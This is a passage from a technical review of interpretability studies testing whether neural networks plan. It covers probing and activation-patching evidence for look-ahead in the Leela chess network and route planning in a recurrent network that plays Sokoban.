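| Causal use | The examples determine the forecast, but no later action is involved | Passes |
| Compared alternatives | Adjusts a slope, compares no actions | Main algorithm fails |
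| Working back from the end | No end to work back from | Passes |
| Separate standard of choice | Judges slopes by their fit to the data | Takes its goal from the input |

The line-fitting network is an example of learned inference. It comes close to having a separate standard, because one number in the constructed layer, the learning rate, controls the direction of every adjustment. Reversing its sign would move the slope towards a worse fit and change the forecast at x = 3 to −1.5. But this standard ranks explanations rather than the results of actions.

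The tree network has look-ahead, since it uses nodes further along the path to choose the next one, but its main algorithm doesn't compare alternatives. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal produces a single route without exploring other branches. The dead-end rule is closer to a comparison because it scores the possible next nodes by whether the path could continue from them. But this rule checks only one step ahead and applies a fixed formula to the edges, so it is at most a very limited form of planning.

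Saparov and colleagues' network is harder to classify. It builds up sets of reachable nodes across the whole graph, including branches that miss the goal, so it may have the information needed to compare possible next nodes. However, the analysis traced only how these sets merge along the correct path. To test whether the network compares branches, researchers could edit the set for a wrong branch to include the goal, then check whether the network became more likely to take that branch.

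Even a positive result would not show whether the network can prefer one successful route to another. A tree contains one path to the goal, and a path-star graph has one correct arm. Saparov and colleagues sometimes used graphs with several routes, but they picked one at random as the training answer and accepted any of them in testing. A network could therefore score perfectly on all three tasks by working out which steps lead to the goal, without judging which route is better.

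## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Unlike those path-finding tasks, chess requires a network to evaluate which of several options is better, because a position usually offers many legal moves whose value depends on what both players do next. Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which its developers built to win games, not to study planning. They found good evidence that in some positions the network uses information about its own later moves to choose the current one.

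### A network that predicts the result of a search

The full Leela engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network makes one forward pass per move, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. It is still a strong player. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

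The network has 109 million parameters and 24 attention heads in each layer. Leela's current network, which Monroe and colleagues describe, has 191 million parameters. Older Leela networks were convolutional, so each square took in information from adjacent squares, one step at a time. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that these convolutional networks often missed ideas involving squares far apart. The newer networks have one token per square and attention between all squares, so information can cross the board in a single layer.

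The output step gives each move a score that depends on only two squares. For a move from square s to square t, the score is

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t),

where a(s) is a vector computed from the final activation at the starting square and b(t) is one computed from the final activation at the landing square. Anything the network has worked out elsewhere on the board must reach one of these two squares to affect the move's score. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. This told them where to look.

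Leela's network learns to match the share of search visits that each move received. A move gets more visits if the network already rates it highly or if it leads to positions that the network evaluates well. Suppose that the search makes 800 visits, 600 of them starting with a knight move and 200 with a rook move. The target probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, and training lowers the cross-entropy

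−sum over moves of (share of visits) × log(predicted probability).

Predicting 0.5 for each move costs 0.69. Predicting the correct shares costs 0.56, the lowest possible value.

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run with an earlier Leela network, so it predicts another player's search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also describes a newer Leela network as imitating recorded search statistics. The visit counts in these statistics reflect many later positions, but the network receives only the position where the search began. Good predictions alone don't show whether it looks ahead.

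### Finding positions that need look-ahead

Strong players choose many of their moves by recognising patterns, and Leela may do the same, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

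They applied three filters:

- A much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, had to give every one of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less. This removed puzzles that simple pattern recognition could solve.
- The full network had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%. If it failed a puzzle, the researchers wouldn't know which of many wrong continuations to look for inside it.
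- The weaker network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. With an obvious reply, there is only one third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging which seemed interesting, and did not adjust the thresholds in response to the results.

One puzzle serves as an example throughout the work. White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. White's queen covers g8, so the king can't escape there, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

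Activation patching also needs a slightly altered version of each position. The researchers' program generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a change only if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while lowering the weaker network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these might just have created another attractive move. From the remaining changes, it chose the one that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least.

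In the example, the change is on h6, between h4 and the king. A piece there blocks the rook's check and spoils the combination. The weaker network rates the knight move about the same as before, but Leela no longer plays it.

The original Leela network receives the last eight positions of the game, and inventing a plausible altered history for every puzzle would have been difficult. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy to work from the current position alone, and it played as well as the original. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same copy. This network can't carry a plan over from one turn to the next. If it uses the rook move when choosing the knight move, it has to work out the rook move in that pass, then work it out again two moves later.

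### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the main experiment, the researchers patched activations from the altered position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-odds of the winning move fell. In the example, the most important square changes as the network computes:

| Layers | Most important square | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The square where the two positions differ |
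| Middle, around layer 10 | h4 | The rook's landing square on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The knight's landing square on the first move |

The first and last rows follow from how the network works. At the start, h6 is the only square where the inputs differ, and at the end, the output step computes the knight move's score partly from g6. The middle row is surprising because the knight move's score depends heavily on what the network has stored at h4 around layer 10, even though neither the knight nor the pawn that takes it ever touches that square. The natural interpretation is that the network first uses h6 to compute whether the rook move succeeds, then uses the result to score the knight move.

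The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Excluding the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A drop of 1.88 would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%, while a drop of 0.55 would reduce it to 37%.

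This comparison is demanding because any of the 61 other squares could produce a large effect. If the third move's landing square mattered only because it was in a busy part of the board, some other square should often have mattered just as much. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the network treats this square as special, but it is less informative about what the network stores there. The activation at h4 might represent "the rook gives mate here", or something simpler, such as an open line from h4 to the king.

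The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers aren't sure why. They had selected puzzles where the reply was obvious, so the network may not have needed to store much about it. Hiding the opponent's best reply from the network also may not make the first move look any worse. The researchers are also unsure why information about a move seems to sit mainly on its landing square and much less on its starting square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Leela network, found that the information that decides a move gathers on both squares as it passes through the layers.

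### One entry in one attention head

If the network stores important information at h4 in layer 10 and that information has to reach g6 by the end, some component must move it. Jenner and colleagues looked for this component by patching the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

Each head produces a 64 × 64 table whose 4,096 entries set how much information each square takes from each other square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12's table was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this is the entry from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because the information goes from a later move's square to an earlier move's.

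They then set that one entry, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

The timing also fits the patching results. The third move's landing square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's landing square matters more.

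In most puzzles, however, removing the entry made much less difference. Other heads may carry the same information in those puzzles, or the network may not depend on it. The experiment shows that this route exists and that some decisions rely on it, but it does not explain how the network handles a typical puzzle.

### Heads that follow the pieces

Looking ahead to the third move also means working out what that move would achieve. Leela has attention heads that seem suited to this, because their attention follows how a particular piece moves. In a knight head, for example, each square attends mainly to squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found few queen heads and suspect the network handles queens by combining the rook and bishop heads.

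To test whether these heads help analyse the third move, they blocked the information flowing out of the move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would make the move. In the example, they would block what the rook heads carry away from h4, except for what goes to the rook's current square, d4. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble working out that a rook on h4 attacks the king.

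This test used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that there were moves left to analyse. The cut lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Making the same cut in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did cutting off a random square in the correct heads.

If the damage came only from the unusual state that zeroing can create, it should have appeared in these controls too. The result supports the idea that the network works out what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet. The heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as tracking which squares a piece attacks now, and the researchers don't claim that look-ahead is the heads' main purpose.

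### Reading the third move from the first position

The experiments so far show that the third move's landing square matters, but not that the network represents which move will happen there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the square. They modelled it on the way L12H12 matches one square with another. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe scores every square y on the board as a candidate for the third:

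score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first)) + c.

Here h(y) is the network's activation at square y, and h(first) is its activation at the first move's landing square. U and V are learned matrices that reduce each activation from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece starts from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square generally rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%. Sandmann and colleagues later used the same criteria to select puzzles for the network. They got 23,601 puzzles and a probe accuracy of 90%.

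This is good evidence that Leela passes the test of a readable future. The result from the random network shows that the probe isn't working out the move itself from scrambled information about the position. The stricter comparison is with a probe that is given only a description of the board and the first move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) made this comparison with a different kind of chess model, which draws its moves as images, and found that the model's activations predicted future moves better than the board description did.

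The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move for the probe to read. The selection also ensures that the third move the probe reads is the one Leela would play on reaching that position.

### How far the results extend

The filtering changed the kind of puzzles in the set as well as their difficulty. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. This is typical of sacrifices like the one on g6, where one player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The weaker network probably misses such moves more often because they look bad at first.

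Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments separately on the two kinds of puzzle. The effects were generally much stronger when the squares were the same. When the squares were different, most results kept the same pattern, but the result for L12H12 reversed, and removing the single entry had a smaller effect than removing the other 4,095 together. The head may therefore have a different function in these positions. The researchers also tested whether it was sending information to the second move's landing square instead, but that route mattered even less. Most of the evidence for a head that carries information back from a later move therefore comes from sacrifices.

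Leela has one output that scores moves and another that estimates the probability of a win, draw or loss, both computed from the same 15 layers. The researchers got similar results when they measured changes in the estimated chance of winning instead of changes in the move scores. This suggests that the look-ahead takes place in the shared layers and affects both outputs.

A more important limit is that every experiment looked for a line of play the researchers already knew. If Leela also represents a tempting line that fails, or a second line that wins, these methods would have missed it. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they don't have a precise account of the algorithm it uses. They don't claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do.

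### Jenner's later assessment

In Filan's podcast episode *38.3* (2024), Jenner said that the probe result would be very suggestive on its own but hard to interpret. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the network's output, but they are less obviously about look-ahead. Jenner's argument from them is that certain small changes do far more damage than others, and that he and his colleagues could find no other good explanation.

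Jenner said that a small intervention often reduced the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%. But some puzzles showed almost no effect, even after filtering. He could explain many of these cases individually, though he accepted that readers might not find such explanations convincing. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, because a mechanism is probably hard for a network to switch off completely, and that in many positions simpler rules are already enough to choose the move.

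The team could not use the probe to control the network. Subtracting the direction the probe found often made the network play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. They also had no result in which adding a different future move made the network choose a first move to suit it. The evidence for causal use is therefore incomplete, because the patches show only that the network depends on the information it stores about the third move.

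Jenner also described two algorithms that would fit the results equally well. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that sets it up, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs a tree from the goal. Or it might consider several first moves, find a good continuation for each, and use the continuations to evaluate the first moves. Only the second algorithm would clearly pass the test of compared alternatives.

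He had hoped this kind of work would lead to general methods for detecting planning inside AI systems, but in hindsight he thought it had probably done only a modest amount to reduce the risks from AI. Chess has simple rules, and he suspected that the signs of look-ahead in Leela were unusually clean. Planning in a language model could look quite different.

The team briefly tried an experiment that bears on whether Leela compares alternatives. They used positions in which either of two first moves would start a winning attack. When they interfered with the network's information about one of these moves, its estimate of the position stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. One would expect this if the estimate depends on the better of the two moves, or on whether at least one of them works. But the team tried this on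 only a few positions and never published it, because they had no easy way to find many more like them.

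## Whether Leela's look-ahead amounts to search

A network can look ahead without searching if it follows one line of play and doesn't compare it with any other. In a post about their work, Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network could examine a single promising attack and, on finding that it fails, choose a safe-looking move without checking where that move leads. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the published experiments followed only one.

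### Longer lines and second lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move (the solver's fourth) it was only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, while patching the fifth move's square mattered in most groups of puzzles. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore fairly good up to the fifth move but weak for the seventh.

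The effect of a later move's square depended on where the pieces landed. The third move's square had the largest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square the solver first moved to, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. It had the smallest effect when the solver's third move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The fifth move's square followed the same ordering. L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, sometimes carried it from the fifth move's square too. Cruz concludes that the network probably reuses one mechanism to look different numbers of moves ahead.

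To look for a second line of play, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. The next two moves in each line had to be at least 70% likely, and the lines had to use different squares and not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. He then patched in activations from an altered board, one square at a time. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did so too, and the same was true with A and B reversed.

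Part of this result follows from how the output step works. Suppose A and B each have a 45% probability and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1 but not A's, A's probability rises to 63% because the probabilities must add up to 1. The network needn't have compared the two moves before that step. The effect of the third move's square is more informative, since it suggests that each first move's score depends on information about its own continuation. Picking the higher score is a shallow search if that information includes how well the line turns out, but not if it only marks a familiar attacking pattern.

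The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and the groups Cruz plotted contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela also noticeably preferred one of the two moves. Cruz accepts that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### The case for multi-move patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post by the user p.b., argues that Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. Leela could have learned to recognise the set-up for the knight sacrifice on g6, then learned exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. Such a pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would damage it just as it would damage a search.

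The two explanations imply different behavior in unfamiliar positions. If no bishop had ever blocked such a check in training, a network relying on the pattern would miss the block, but one that worked through the moves could still find it.

To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and whose solutions are usually hard to guess. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German chess composition society, p.b. kept 1,895 that had standard rules and exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. p.b. then used Leela's separate estimate of the game's outcome to check whether the network had worked out why the move wins, since a network that had found a forced mate should rate a win as almost certain.

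Leela's estimated probability of winning averaged only about 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it missed, regardless of the mate's length. The estimate also fell to nearly zero when White was far behind in material, even if Leela had picked the winning move. Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, which p.b. attributes to the shorter problems having more surprising first moves. p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, though it may contribute occasionally.

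Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move without detecting the tactic behind it. His own puzzles had defeated a much weaker network, so a correct answer to them was better evidence that Leela had detected the tactic. He agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but thought the test problems were too unusual to rule out a larger role. His reply seems right, because the test is good evidence that Leela can choose a winning move without working out the win, but doesn't show that it does so in the puzzles Jenner studied.

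Results on mates from real games also differ from those on composed problems. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested BT4, a newer Leela network, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

| Length of forced mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

BT4 solves 77.2% of mates in four but 58.0% of mates in five. Longer mates require more correct moves from the side giving mate, so the network has more chances to go wrong, but this probably isn't the whole explanation for the drop. If the mate in four that remains after the first move of a mate in five is as hard as a typical mate in four, BT4 finds that first move about 58.0/77.2 = 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 94% for the first move of a mate in three. So the first move seems to get harder to find as the mate gets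 longer. A limited search would produce this decline, but so would pattern recognition, because long combinations are rarer and more varied.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues followed Leela's choice of move through the layers, using the network that Jenner and Cruz had studied. To adapt the logit lens to Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling steps between them. They then entered each layer's provisional top move in a tournament as if it came from a separate player. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

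| Where the move is read | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

More than half of the total gain comes after layer 11, which is also where L12H12 moves information about the third move to the first move's square. The middle layers may still contain substantial useful information despite their low ratings, since the logit lens misses whatever hasn't yet reached a move's two squares.

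One puzzle shows how much the provisional choice can change between layers. The solution is a knight sacrifice on g3, followed by a rook move to h6 that gives mate. The sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27%. At layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen has 49%. The rook move to h6 leads at layer 12 with 52%, but the sacrifice is first in the final output with 88%. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook move as a positional idea. It is also the third move of the solution, counting the opponent's reply, so the lens may have picked up information about that move before the network had finished using it.

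In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the solution ranks first at some middle layer but later drops from first place and never regains it. Using Jenner's selection criteria, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network could finish the combination if someone else started it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%.

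A middle layer could have found these solutions by luck, because most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, and the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the single attention entry between the third and first moves' squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases, as it had in solved puzzles.

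In 29.9% of the puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the solution still led at layer 13, removing the entry made the solution lose its lead. Look-ahead was clearly part of the reason the solution was ahead in these puzzles. In the rest, the solution may have led because of other look-ahead routes or a simple preference for checks. The evidence that look-ahead is present in forgotten puzzles is therefore stronger than the evidence that it found the solution in every one.

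### What a computed line can fail to do

The forgotten puzzles show that a line the network represents can affect its move probabilities without deciding its move. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the attention entry cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. This large change in log-odds shows that the network uses information about the later move. But a program that always plays the top move would have played the same wrong move either way. To show that the represented line decides the move, researchers also have to measure how often removing the entry changes the top choice. A wrong move also isn't evidence that the network failed to look ahead.

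Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the solver a higher chance of winning after the correct move, so a program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. Either the network didn't make this comparison in its original forward pass, or it made something like it and later layers outweighed the result. Nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, which even a short, reliable search would have solved.

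Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they averaged the change each move would cause in a score, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a sacrifice that reduces it by 30, the average change is 14 − 9 = 5 points. In later layers, probability increasingly shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

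The researchers then steered the network against this preference. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in layer 13's activations that most increased the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering along random directions had much less effect.

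This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. But with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the result doesn't show that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already computed. Making a network more likely to attack will help with puzzles whose solutions are often sacrifices, even if the network hasn't calculated why a particular sacrifice works.

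The preference may also be useful in ordinary games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that training BT4 on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points, though the loss could have other causes.

### Separate features for separate moves

Following individual features through the network might show whether it compares candidate moves. Lin and colleagues broke BT4's computation into sparse features, using transcoders for its MLPs and a similar method, Lorsa, for attention. Lorsa replaces the attention heads with many much simpler ones, only a few of which are active at each square. To find the features behind a move, the researchers removed each feature's contribution and measured the change in the move's probability. They then linked the most influential features by how strongly each affected later ones, and called the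 result a reasoning pathway.

They compared the pathways for the network's two most likely moves with three metrics:

- Path overlap is the number of features the two pathways share, divided by the number of different features in both. With 100 features per pathway, it averaged 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when the two were close.
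- Path cohesion measures how much removing an earlier feature weakens later features in the same pathway. In positions with a strong preference, it was 67.1%.
- Path coupling measures the same effect between features in different pathways. In those positions, it was only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. This counts against a step-by-step search in which the result for one move determines which move the network examines next, but it is compatible with a search that evaluates several moves separately and leaves the choice to the output step. However, a network with a separate pattern recogniser for each move would also have low overlap and low coupling. The metrics measure how separate the computations for two moves are, not whether either computation predicts where the move leads.

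In the main case study, White can mate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects it and a black knight blocks the rook that would otherwise defend h7. The network represents both facts. When the researchers cut the links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. When they copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook could reach it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

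The mate's probability also depends on White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raises the probability to 91.7%, and leaving it on the board but removing the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think BT4 overvalues defensive considerations connected with the pawn. They traced part of the effect through a feature for exchanging queens, but steering that feature directly raised the mate's probability by less than four percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

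A network that had worked out the position after the queen's capture would have found checkmate whether or not the pawn was there. In this position, BT4 seems to add up signs for and against a move without checking its result. BT4 solves 99.9% of mates in one, so such failures are rare, but a search that reliably checked even one move ahead would never fail this way.

### A search compressed into recognition

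Leela's network learns to predict how a search distributes its visits, so it may have come to recognise, from the results of many searches, the features of a position that usually lead the search to favour a move. Those features could include squares that matter several moves later. This would explain Jenner's results without any comparison inside the network, because the search program that produced the training data would already have done the comparing.

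The forgotten puzzles fit this explanation well. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the training search to these puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution, but the network failed to predict it. These positions probably never occurred in training, and a compressed approximation learned mostly from positions where caution works would be expected to fail on them. But an internal search that evaluates positions poorly could also fail on them.

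Further training also seems to have changed how BT4 ranks moves more than it taught the network to find new ones. After 2,000 steps of training on self-play games, its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had usually ranked the solution second or third, and had always given it a probability of at least about 5%.

Pure recognition of specific positions is less plausible, because the same attention head helps with third and fifth moves, and the heads that follow each piece's movements are useful in many kinds of position. Jenner sees recognition and search as the ends of a spectrum. A network might recognise a rook mate on one square, then on any square of the same file, then any rook mate, and eventually any attack that traps a piece. As its patterns become more general, they become harder to distinguish from an algorithm.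 He places Leela between the extremes and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

The evidence suggests that Leela's network relies mainly on recognition but has some reusable mechanisms for looking ahead. It can represent more than one line of play, and information about later moves affects how it scores the first moves. The evidence does not show that it compares lines by how well they end.

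### Separating recognition from comparison

In the discussion of Jenner's post, p.b. proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. The mate-prediction examples would omit one type of mating combination, but the move examples would include it. A network that looks ahead could use the moves it had learned to reach the final position and recognise the mate, while one that relied on patterns would never have learned to connect this combination with mate. Jenner objected that a network might pass this test anyway if both predictions came from the same layers, especially if the omitted combination was narrow.

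A stricter version would withhold the combination from all training data. For example, researchers could remove every position where a knight sacrifice opens a file for a mating rook, but keep other knight sacrifices and other rook mates. If the network then rated the sacrifice no higher when it worked than when it failed, it would probably have been relying on recognizing the whole combination. If it rated the sacrifice higher when it worked, it would have joined familiar parts into a new line, although it might have examined only that line.

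To test whether the network compares lines, researchers would also need positions with two good moves, as in Cruz's experiment, and would have to change the network's information about how each line ends. Suppose line A gives an 80% chance of winning and line B gives 70%. If an edit lowers A's predicted result to 60%, a network that compares results should switch to B, and its estimate for the position should fall to 70%. Lowering A further, to 30%, should change neither the choice of move nor the estimate. If the estimate kept falling, the network would more likely be adding up signs of a good position than choosing the better line.

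This would be stronger evidence than a change in move probabilities, which the output step can produce by itself. To get it, researchers would need a representation of how well each line ends that they can edit without changing the rest of the position. The studies of Leela have found features for the value of the position as a whole, but not for the value of each line.

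## A Sokoban network that builds and revises plans

The studies of Leela could not show that it compares lines of play by how well they end. The evidence is better for a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have watched this network lay out routes, drop the ones that fail and choose between the ones that work. However, its developers trained it to earn reward, and it learned to predict only how much reward it would get, so it isn't a predictive model. It is good evidence of what learned planning can look like inside a network, but it doesn't show that training on prediction produces planning.

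### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels in this research have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, called DRC. Its internal state is a stack of grids, called channels, with the same layout as the board. The most studied version has three layers of 32 channels. To update a square, a layer multiplies the activations in the 3 × 3 patch around it by a table of learned weights, called a kernel, and adds up the results. It uses the same kernels for every square.

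The network runs its three layers three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The network carries its state over from one move to the next. Information mostly spreads one square per layer, though a shortcut gives every square a summary of the whole board.

The network gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. Training adjusts the weights in the direction

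(g − v) × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to its action a, g is the reward that followed, and v is the reward the network had expected. An action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely. Nobody gave the network a search program or a model of how boxes move.

Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it plans. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for I2A, a network built to simulate future moves. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. Standing still reveals nothing new about the board, so the network must have used the time to compute something useful.

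Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Making it stand still for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the circles it would have started in its first few moves. The researchers also replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for 30 steps or more. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network extra time to compute. But many kinds of gradual computation benefit from more time, so these results don't show whether the network is comparing routes.

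### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network and tested it against their three conditions for planning. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For most squares the answer is "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square. Together, the answers form a map of arrows showing where the agent and the boxes will go.

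A probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time, so the researchers scored the probes by F1, which is

2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's arrows that are correct and R is the share of the true arrows that it finds. In the second layer, F1 was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction of push. A probe that saw the board itself, in a 3 × 3 patch around the square, never got above 0.42. The network clearly has a readable future. It doesn't seem to store this future as a list of moves, because probes for the action it would take a given number of steps later did only slightly better than probes that saw the raw board.

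The arrows change as the network computes. Some chains of arrows start at the boxes and grow towards the targets, while others start at the targets and grow backwards. Several chains often grow in the same tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until the network redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after play had started, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

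The researchers picked these examples from levels they had built to make plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a plan. Two broader measurements support the same interpretation. In one, the researchers held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows predicted the agent's later moves more accurately over those ticks.

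The other measurement used levels where the obvious first push puts a box onto a nearby target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of these levels without extra time. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the network needed three steps of standing still to do the same. We would expect this if a chain of arrows has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

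### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the arrows. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box, and the network normally took the short one. At each step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network took the long route and still solved the level. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, along with the rates for random directions of similar size.

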